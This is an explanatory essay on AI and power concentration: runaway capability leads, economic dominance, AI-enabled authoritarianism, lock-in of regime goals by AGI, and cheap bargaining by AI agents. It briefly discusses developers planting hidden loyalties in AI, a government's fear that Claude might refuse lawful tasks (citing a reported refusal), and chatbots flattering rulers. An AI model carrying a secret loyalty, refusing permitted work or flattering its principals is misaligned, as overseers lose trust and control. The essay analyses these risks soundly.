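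Progress could speed up by itself if AI did the research that improves AI. In a simple model, a developer's growth rate is proportional to its current level, so capability follows Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting level and k sets the pace. Suppose k is 0.1 per year, the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower starts at 1. After five years they are at 2.4 and 2. After nine years they are at 110 and 10, so the leader has gone from 10% ahead to 11 times the follower's level.

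The follower stays 11 months behind the leader, so it reaches every level the leader reached unless the leader uses that time to stop it. The outcome depends on whether the leader can do something in those months that its rivals can't undo. The formula eventually gives infinite capability, so it can only describe the period before some limit slows progress.

Seizing power would be harder than one might infer from the numbers, because being 64 times better at software research doesn't make a system 64 times better at winning wars. Factories take time to build, experiments take time to run, and a nuclear-armed country may be able to deter an attacker that is far ahead in AI. A very capable AI might find ways round these obstacles, but we can't conclude that it could from a large lead on a graph of capability.

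### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that leads in AI might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Suppose it produces 20% of the world's output and grows by 30% a year because of AI, while everywhere else grows by 3%. After t years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is (0.2/0.8) × (1.3/1.03)^t. The country passes half of world output after about six years and reaches 90%, a ratio of 9, after ln 36/ln(1.3/1.03) ≈ 15.4 years. By then its economy is 57 times as large as at the start. The other countries together produce nearly 60% more than before, but only a tenth of world output.

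The result depends almost entirely on the gap between the growth rates. If other countries copied enough of the leader's technology to grow by 15% a year, the leader would take 29 years to reach 90%, and if they grew by 25%, it would take 91 years. The example rests on the very large assumption that the leader can keep its technology to itself for 15 years.

Davidson analyses the problem more carefully in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. He assumes that once AI and robots can do all the work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, so growth rates rise with the size of the economy instead of being fixed in advance. On these assumptions, if countries don't trade or copy one another, the one that starts out biggest eventually produces nearly everything. He acknowledges that most economists don't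 expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade makes this much harder. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to begin with. He thinks the United States might reach about 70% if AI gave it as large a boost as the Industrial Revolution gave Britain. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

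No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines and materials from many parts of the world. Davidson thinks a leading country could still separate gradually from the others if it accepted a temporary loss of output. If its economy were doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. Chinese developers built on American training techniques to make the model DeepSeek-R1, and it is difficult to stop foreign buyers from taking a robot apart. No single country has most of the world's workers and factories. An American AI company would make more money by helping German factories build robots than by leaving them idle, but the robots would then be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology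 from spreading.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks this would become much easier once AI replaced human researchers. There would be no employees to bribe or hire away, and the leader could stop its AI systems from leaking. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This argument is good for research secrets but weaker for products, since the leader would still have to keep its robots away from customers.

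Domestic pressure to trade is another obstacle to dominance that a coup could remove. Competing companies want to export, and many voters would object to shutting out friendly democracies. Davidson suggests that a small group that had taken over a country and ran it with obedient AI could much more easily block profitable exports to gain dominance later.

He also considers whether a single company could do it. If it started with $1 trillion of machinery and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He originally said he would bet against such fast doubling soon after AI matches humans, and estimated a doubling time of about a year, but he later came to think monthly doubling was more plausible. The company would also have to keep its own government from intervening during those nine months.

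Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention by other countries, but a slow economic route to dominance would give them plenty of time to respond. In the 15-year example, they could watch their share of output shrink every year and form alliances, cut off supplies or threaten war, though they would still have to agree to act.

### How long do leads last now?

At present, no developer keeps the lead for long. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

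This is good evidence that developers can currently catch up with one another. But the index ranks models rather than companies, so the count can rise when a company overtakes its own earlier model. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to particular tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are. The index also can't include systems that outsiders don't know about.

A seven-week lead could matter much more if AI research became self-accelerating. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 10% ahead. If it doubled every week, the leader would be ahead by a factor of 128. The leader might also stop releasing its best models, since using them for research would be worth more than selling them, and rivals would then have less to copy. But seven weeks is very little time to build weapons or replace an army. A leader would have to do most of its damage through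 computers and persuasion, or find a way to hold its rivals back while it built up physical force.

### Could AI refuse to take part?

If human refusals protect a country, one way to keep that protection is to build AI that also refuses. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to follow the law even when their users tell them not to. They consider this especially important for agents working in government. Such an agent would refuse an office-holder's order to arrest the opposition or to ignore an election result.

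In some respects, AI systems could be better than soldiers at refusing illegal orders. Nobody can threaten an AI's family, and a thousand copies could all refuse without first checking whether the others would. But the copies would also all make the same mistakes, and the law isn't always clear or good. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. AI that followed the law as written might have helped the Nazis carry out the persecution that followed.

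Governments and companies could also require several people to approve dangerous uses. Suppose each of three officials would approve an unlawful order 10% of the time and a proper one 90% of the time. If at least two must approve, 2.8% of unlawful orders and 97.2% of proper ones get through, so the rule does better on both than a single official would. But this works only if the officials decide independently. If one leader appoints all three and can dismiss them, requiring two approvals may protect people little better than requiring one.

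Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties. Auditors can't rely on test conversations alone, because a system might behave normally until a rare situation arose. They also need to know how the system was trained and who could change it, and they need records that no single insider can alter. The auditors must also be independent, because a leader who could choose them might be able to hide a loyalty from everyone else.

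Some developers have published rules for their models that cover seizures of power. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still check the result, and whether those involved rely on secrecy. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

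Such rules let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them, and the company can rewrite them. Anthropic's constitution covers the models Anthropic offers to the public, and some specialised models may follow different rules. The rules may also fail to stop a power grab because it consists largely of ordinary tasks. One copy of a model might plan troop transport, another draft an emergency decree and a third manage the payroll, and it's possible that none would have enough information to object.

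These safeguards work best together, and no one has tested any of them against a real coup attempt. They also create a new problem, because a company that can make its model refuse to help a would-be dictator can also make it refuse to help an elected government.

### Who may refuse whom?

In 2026, this difficulty led to a lawsuit. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US defence department, but its terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from the court's opinion, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January to add a term allowing "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

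The government's response went well beyond ending a contract. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the record justifying these actions "slim".

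Two courts then reached different results under different laws. The Californian court ruled for Anthropic in August. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the government had broken the statute it relied on and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. That ruling allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the department, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

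The appeals judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, they held that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. According to another law firm's analysis, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required a malicious motive.

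The government's fear resembles the fear of hidden loyalties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that reasoning, almost any outside developer could be a risk. The court may still have been right, since an army does have to trust whoever trains its AI systems.

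Supporters of the government's position stress democratic control. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, who said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a conservative think tank, Joel Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology the army depends on. On this view, soldiers could die if Claude refused to help in the middle of an operation, and that choice should not belong to Anthropic, which nobody elected.

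In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility. On 18 November, the government asked the full court to reject the petition, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

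Both sides have a point about coups. A government that can punish any supplier for refusing will find it easier to assemble machines that never refuse orders. But no private company should have sole power to decide when an army's machines work, and a company with that power could even stop the lawful government from defending itself against a coup. The power to refuse is still less dangerous than the power to command, since Anthropic's terms could stop Claude from watching Americans but couldn't make the army do anything.

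One supplier's refusal also achieves little if the department can buy a similar model from another company. And a promise to allow only lawful uses protects people only as far as the law does. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance by AI, for example, the limit would no longer depend on which company won the contract or on the contract's terms. The army would know in advance what its machines would refuse to do. A president who wanted to remove the limit would have to ask Congress to change the law or else break it, and AI that followed the law would refuse to help break it.

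## Does AI strengthen authoritarian rule, and could it make it permanent?

AI has helped the Chinese police contain protest, and police spending on AI has helped Chinese companies develop more of it. But digital technology doesn't always favour rulers. Mobile phones have made protest easier in Africa, and the mobile internet has made many governments less popular. It is much harder to say whether AI could make a regime permanent, because the arguments concern machines nobody has built and periods far longer than any modern dictatorship has lasted.

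### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues measured how unrest affects Chinese police forces' purchases of facial-recognition AI, and whether those purchases reduce later unrest. They used a database of world news to identify 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands on the government and threats such as a planned boycott. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

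They first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy more AI. In simplified form, their equation is AI(i, t+1) = β × unrest(i, t) + αₜ + γᵢ, where i is a prefecture (the level of government below a province) and t is a quarter of a year. The term αₜ accounts for nationwide changes in each quarter, and γᵢ for lasting differences between prefectures. They estimate β at about 0.2, which means that a rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a common unit of variation, was followed by a rise in police purchases of AI of about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

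Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might cause both unrest and AI purchases, so the team used the weather, which can keep people at home or cause damage that angers them. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helped predict whether unrest would also break out in a given prefecture. Officials don't control the weather, so the unrest it causes gives a cleaner test of whether unrest leads to purchases. The estimated effect using this method was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

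It is harder to tell whether the AI reduced unrest, because the police buy most where people protest most, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it causes protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how strongly the same kind of weather led to unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more AI weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where the police had accumulated both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone didn't suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result is explained by places with police AI being better run.

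The result is less certain than the finding about purchases. In two of four versions of the analysis, the reduction of a quarter passed only a weak statistical test. Although the weather is nearly random, the police chose where to install AI. News reports may also miss protests, though the team found similar numbers in data from Radio Free Asia. People who stay at home because a camera might recognise them may be just as angry as before.

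A year after police forces bought AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. This is a small piece of evidence that AI lets rulers manage with fewer people. The forces were still far from fully automated, since they needed people to make arrests.

The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Many of these were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police work gives companies access to huge amounts of data, which they can use to train other products. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) similarly argues that authoritarian government usually harms innovation, but the data it collects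 could help AI research.

Protest could therefore lead to police contracts, which lead to better AI, which reduces protest. Beraja and colleagues call a stable version of this cycle "AI-tocracy". They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. They also say most of the new products are small inventions rather than breakthroughs. The cycle could break if companies feared that the government would seize their property.

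### When networks help citizens

Mobile phones, an earlier technology, had the opposite effect on protest in Africa. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) compared the spread of basic mobile phone coverage with protests across the continent between 1998 and 2012. Coverage might spread fastest in cities, where people protest more anyway, so the study used differences in lightning, because frequent strikes damage phone equipment and slow network construction. Before mobile phones arrived, places with more lightning had neither more nor fewer protests, which suggests that lightning affects protest only through its effect on phone coverage.

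*Liberation Technology*, the researchers' summary of their work for Microeconomic Insights, reports that phones led to more protest only when the economy was doing badly. When economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none. The effect was stronger in countries that weren't democracies and where the state controlled the traditional media.

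About half of the effect came from better information, since people with phones reacted more strongly to a bad economy. The other half came from coordination, since they also reacted more strongly to their neighbours' protests. The households in the irrigation valley needed this coordination to refuse the warden together. But a protest doesn't necessarily change anything. These phones also mostly allowed only calls and text messages, and governments have since had years to learn how to monitor smartphones.

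*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to study the effects of 3G networks, which let people browse the web and watch videos on their phones. In an average region, 39% of the population gained 3G coverage during that time, which reduced the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. The share who thought the government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77%.

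People seem to have learned accurate information about their governments from their phones. Real corruption scandals raised people's estimates of corruption more where 3G was available. In the few countries with hardly any corruption, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G made the government more popular. It had no effect on confidence in the local police, whose work people can judge without the internet.

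Citizens who lose confidence in a government don't necessarily gain more control over it. In Europe, the average region's 3G expansion reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points, and only populist parties gained, on both the right and the left. Guriev and colleagues couldn't test how much of this shift was due to false stories, which spread through the same networks.

The most important finding for authoritarian rule is that 3G reduced confidence in government only in countries that didn't censor the internet, even though people in countries with censorship also went online more when 3G arrived. So a government that censors the internet can get much of its economic benefit and avoid at least some of the political harm.

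### Why uncensored access wasn't enough

Giving people a way round censorship may not be enough to defeat it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) followed 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They gave a randomly chosen group free tools for visiting blocked websites. Nearly half of the students who received only the tools never used them, and almost none of those who did use them read blocked foreign news.

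For four months, some of the students with access could also earn $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes tools for getting round censorship. After the quizzes ended, these students still spent 3.4 more minutes a week on leading foreign news sites than students with access alone. Of the students who had used the uncensored internet for the first time, 23% later paid $4.50 a month to keep their access.

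The reading made the students more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on leaving the country. Lantern reports that encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes Chen and Yang measured. But the students passed on little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship could survive even if many more people gained uncensored access, because few would look for political news and those who did wouldn't inform enough others.

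Yang told the American Economic Association that researchers had paid too much attention to the supply of information and too little to demand for it, and that "we need to tell people where to look." An AI assistant could make this much less necessary, because someone who asked why food prices had risen might hear about a government mistake without having searched for it. But a government that controlled the assistant could just as easily leave the mistake out of everyone's answers, and people who never thought of looking elsewhere wouldn't notice.

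### Language models as censors

China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. In early 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu published a comparison of how language models from China and from other countries answer questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused much more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. These results show censorship in the answers, but Pan and Xu did not measure how it affects readers.

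A government can influence foreign models too. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight and colleagues found large amounts of text from Chinese state media in public collections of training data. When they trained a model on additional state propaganda, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about them in Chinese than in English. The developers may not have intended this bias, since censors had already removed many opposing views from the Chinese-language web.

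Language models can also read other people's posts. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently intended for a language model that would flag sensitive material. The topics included rural poverty, corrupt officials and Taiwan. Older software searches mainly for banned words, which people avoid by using puns and historical allusions that a language model can often interpret. The leak doesn't show who built the system or how well it worked.

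AI may change authoritarian rule most by making surveillance cheaper. Suppose a country's people send a billion messages a day and a human censor can read 5,000 of them. Reading them all would take 200,000 censors, any of whom might sympathise with the writers. If a model can read a message for a hundredth of a cent, the same job would cost $100,000 a day.

Democracies use similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems for surveillance, policing or war, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, Moscow's facial-recognition system Sfera, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people in China's Xinjiang region for investigation. The researchers found several of the same features that enable abuse in both democracies and autocracies, such as police using data the state had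 collected for other purposes, and human reviewers not following the rules for checking the machine. They had expected these features to vary greatly between the two.

They also warn that splitting a system among many agencies and companies doesn't necessarily protect anyone, because each can blame the others. However, they studied only systems with enough public documentation, and six cases can't show how common such abuse is. The consequences differ between countries. Amsterdam tested one of the six, a system for detecting possible welfare fraud, and dropped it after finding it was biased, while people in Xinjiang had no such protection.

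Research has measured how protest changes after a government starts using facial recognition, but no study has yet done the same for language models. It's reasonable to expect language models to have a larger effect, because they could identify people when they first suggest protesting, rather than after they have gone out into the street, as facial recognition does.

### How totalitarian regimes have ended

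Stronger control needn't last for ever. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) asks why twentieth-century totalitarian regimes didn't last longer. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, leaders with less faith in the system took over after Stalin and Mao died, and they abandoned totalitarianism. No popular revolt overthrew the ruler in either case.

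Caplan thinks succession is the main weakness of totalitarian rule. A leader can spend decades removing rivals but can't be sure what the next leader believes. Contact with freer countries adds to this uncertainty, because future leaders learn that people elsewhere are richer. In a 2005 Econlib post, he wrote that a totalitarian state could protect its future leaders' faith by isolating them, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

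He considers two developments that could make such rule last. One is technology that solves the problem of succession. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify disloyal people before they rose to power, and drugs that greatly extended life might keep the same leader in charge for centuries. The other is a world government, which would have no freer or richer neighbours. He particularly fears that people might create one to protect themselves from other global catastrophes.

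AI could read everything that candidates for the leadership had ever written and look for doubts they had never expressed openly. If AI could also do research and run factories, an isolated country might keep up with its rivals without letting its scientists read foreign journals. That would remove much of the pressure that Robert Wright expected to push rulers towards freedom.

Three regimes are a very small sample, and North Korea doesn't fit the pattern well. Its rulers have twice handed power from father to son without giving up total control, even though neighbouring South Korea is far richer. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in about nine out of ten cases. A regime can therefore often survive its leader's death without any new technology. This doesn't refute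 Caplan, because a regime can survive and still loosen its control, as the Chinese Communist Party did when it gave up much of its control over private life after Mao's death.

Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. He repeated the figure on Econlib (2008). In the chapter, he lowers it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one remains. These are one economist's personal estimates, and no data could confirm them. They are still useful because they show how much his worry depends on the number of countries, since he puts the risk 250 times higher in the second case than in the first.

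The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, treats permanent totalitarian rule as a serious risk but not a particularly likely one, since the regime would face technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside human extinction, because people couldn't learn from the mistake and try again.

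### Could machines preserve a regime's goals?

Caplan's obstacles arise because rulers are people, who die and change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do at least the intellectual work that people can.

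The institution would first have to preserve its founders' intentions. A written constitution can't do this alone, because later judges have to decide what it means in cases the founders never imagined. But a digital mind can be stored as a file, so the founders could save an AI system that understood their aims in detail, or perhaps a digital copy of a human brain, for later generations to run and consult.

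The file itself need not decay. Suppose a computer keeps three copies, and each binary digit in each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing by accident during a year. Every year, the computer compares the copies and corrects any digit where one copy differs from the other two. The correction fails only if at least two copies change at the same place. The chance of that is about 3 in a million for each digit each year (3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³). With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million. Keeping the copies in different places would also protect the file from fires and earthquakes.

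An AI that runs for centuries might change as it learns, even if its stored file doesn't decay. The institution could regularly restart it from the stored original and have other copies check its decisions for signs of change. AI systems would also work as police, soldiers and officials, so enforcement wouldn't depend on people who might lose faith in the regime. The ruler's death would matter much less, because the AI systems could keep following the ruler's instructions.

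Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say this would be possible, but don't claim it is likely. They also assume that those who hold most of the world's economic and military power support the institution at the start, or at least can't stop it. The institution's goals needn't be tyrannical. People could use the same methods to protect free elections, but later generations then couldn't replace them with something better.

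The argument is weakest where it assumes that an accurately preserved AI system would also judge accurately. A system from the year 2100 would know nothing about the disputes of 2600, so somebody would have to explain them, and that person could influence its decision by leaving things out. If the system investigated for itself, what it learned might change it. Having other copies check its judgement would help only if they didn't make the same mistake, and identical copies usually would. Reliable storage doesn't solve these problems, though a superintelligence might find ways round them.

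### How small would the yearly risk have to be?

If a regime has the same chance h of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. With a 2% yearly chance of collapse, it has about a 13% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 600 million chance of lasting a thousand years. With a 0.01% yearly chance, it has about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
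| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A regime therefore can't become nearly permanent by solving only its biggest problem. Suppose the 2% yearly risk consists of 1% from succession and disloyal elites, 0.7% from foreign rivals and 0.3% from everything else. If AI removes the danger from succession and elites, the yearly risk falls to 1%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is only about 1 in 23,000. If the regime also takes over the whole world and so has no foreign rivals, the remaining 0.3% risk gives it a 5% chance of lasting that long. How long it lasts then depends largely on any small dangers its rulers have overlooked.

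Despite these figures, the chance of permanent rule isn't negligible, because nobody knows what a regime's yearly risk of falling would be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI leaves this risk at 2% and a 10% chance that AI reduces it to 0.01%. The regime then has about a 9% chance of lasting a thousand years, nearly all of which comes from the unlikely case. If it lasted 200 years, the probability that its yearly risk was 0.01% would rise from 10% to about 86%.

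The risk might also change over time. It could fall as the regime improved its surveillance and people forgot that they had ever lived differently, or rise if mistakes accumulated and nobody dared to report them.

### What the ruler doesn't know

Dictators often have poor information because people are afraid to tell them the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated grain harvests to please their superiors. The state took its share based on those false figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

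*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI could make this problem worse, even though a machine that watches everyone might seem to remove the need for honest officials. AI systems learn from what people say and do, and people under a dictatorship hide their opinions. If the government acts on a system's mistaken conclusions, its actions shape the next round of data, which can then appear to confirm the mistake. In a democracy, elections and a free press give leaders some independent evidence when they are wrong.

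For example, suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 people oppose the ruler, and 300 of them say so online when it is safe. After some arrests, only 20 still do. An AI system that estimated opposition from these posts alone would put it at 2% instead of 40%. Collecting ten times as many posts from the same frightened people would increase the system's confidence in its estimate without correcting the error.

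In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument with Chinese censorship data. He found that AI was worse at identifying what censors would want to remove when its training data came from a period of heavier repression. Its accuracy fell most during crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. More data of the same kind didn't easily fix the problem, but data from the uncensored internet outside China helped. If this holds more generally, a world government would lose a source of information about its own people, because there would be no free countries outside it.

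A superintelligence could allow for the effect of fear on what people post, and could also watch what they buy, where they go and whom they avoid. But to check its guesses, it would need some occasions on which people revealed their real opinions, and a clever government can create these. Beraja and colleagues mention the argument that news reports of local unrest help China's central government find out what local officials would rather hide.

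The ruler would also have to want the truth. Officials afraid of delivering bad news might adjust the system to report good news. Even without interference from officials, a system that learns from the ruler's approval might flatter the ruler, as chatbots already tend to do with ordinary users.

Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, give further reasons to doubt that anyone could run a society this way. They argue that networked societies become more complex faster than computers can process the data, that small events can have large and unpredictable effects, and that control from the top discourages the cooperation that produces new ideas. This is a better argument against managing a society well than against keeping it obedient, because a ruler can arrest people who meet to discuss new ideas without being able to predict those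 ideas.

Bad information can therefore make a dictatorship more harmful without ending it. The Communist Party stayed in power after the famine, for example. Mistakes about the army's loyalty or an enemy's strength are much more dangerous to a regime, and a ruler has the strongest reasons to check those things.

### Could rulers control their own machines?

A ruler who replaces disloyal people with AI has to be sure the AI is loyal. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that even the strictest authoritarian state can't fully control autonomous AI. In his account, these systems make decisions their programmers didn't make, and the law can't punish or deter them because they aren't legal persons. States then come to depend on the systems and find it hard to withdraw them.

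Veitch is right that authoritarian governments have no special protection from this. His point about the law matters less to a dictator, who can order technicians to switch off a machine without first deciding whether it has broken a rule. The danger is greater if the police, the army and the power stations all depend on the same AI, because switching it off would then also disarm the government.

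Even AI that does exactly what someone wants might not serve the ruler, because its engineers could secretly make it loyal to themselves, as coup plotters might. The ruler could reduce this danger by dividing control among several teams, but each team would then have some power to refuse orders. A ruler who kept sole control could lose it through a single stolen password or a sudden illness. The ruler would also have to choose between a human heir, who might change the system's goals, and a machine that nobody could correct if its instructions turned out to be wrong. So AI could reduce the problem of succession without eliminating it.

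### Rivals and surprises

A regime that rules only one country still faces outside pressures that could correct it, which Bostrom thought a bad singleton would lack. Some of its neighbours may also develop better AI. Nuclear weapons might deter an invasion but wouldn't remove the other pressures.

This protection depends on at least some neighbouring countries being free. In Orwell's novel, three totalitarian superstates fight one another endlessly, and the war helps each government keep its people poor and obedient. If the leading powers all used AI to prevent dissent, their rivalry would do little to protect their citizens. They might even share their methods, as Chinese companies already do by exporting surveillance systems.

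An AI-run government could use stored copies of its AI to survive natural shocks such as an earthquake or an epidemic, and perhaps a severe solar storm if some copies were well protected. Preparing for a danger nobody has thought of is harder. The regime could keep large reserves and several different kinds of AI, since identical systems would all share any unforeseen flaw, but the different kinds might disagree about what the founders wanted.

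## Can AI help people coordinate without a central authority?

People often accept a central authority because reaching agreements among themselves is so much trouble. The ten households in the irrigation valley appointed a warden because each of them would otherwise have shirked. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, could save people most of the effort of finding the other parties to a deal, settling the terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. That would probably make many agreements worthwhile that aren't today. But it wouldn't determine who starts with which rights, or stop people from bluffing or leaving the work to others.

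### Coase on the cost of a deal

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that when one person's activity harms another, stopping it harms the first person. A confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door, but stopping the machinery would have hurt the confectioner. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and that the two sides could often do this by bargaining.

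Suppose a rancher's third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher has to pay for damage, the steer costs him $3. If he doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 not to keep it, so by keeping it he gives up $3. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. If bargaining is free and everyone knows who has which rights, the size of the herd is therefore the same whether or not the rancher is liable for damage, although the law still determines who pays. Later economists named this the Coase theorem.

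In reality, bargaining has a cost. People have to find whom to deal with, tell them what is on offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the others keep to it. Suppose a builder wants to work at night beside 50 households. The work is worth $150 to the builder and costs each household $4 in lost sleep, or $200 in all, so it does more harm than good. If the law allows the work, the households should pay the builder to stop. But if bargaining costs $10 per household, or $500 in all, they make no deal and put up with the noise.

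If AI agents reduce the cost of bargaining to $0.10 per household, the total cost is $5. Each household could then pay the builder $3.50, or $175 in all. The builder would be $25 better off than if they worked, and each household would be $0.40 better off than with the noise. The table compares each case with a quiet night on which nobody pays anybody.

| Who has the right | Bargaining cost per household | Result | Builder | All households | Total |
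| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder may make noise | $10 | Night work | +$150 | −$200 | −$50 |
| Builder may make noise | $0.10 | Quiet, builder paid | +$175 | −$180 | −$5 |
| Households may have quiet | $10 | Quiet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Households may have quiet | $0.10 | Quiet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When bargaining is expensive, the households can sleep only if the law gives them a right to quiet. They can sleep under either law if bargaining is cheap, but they are $180 worse off if the builder has the right to make noise.

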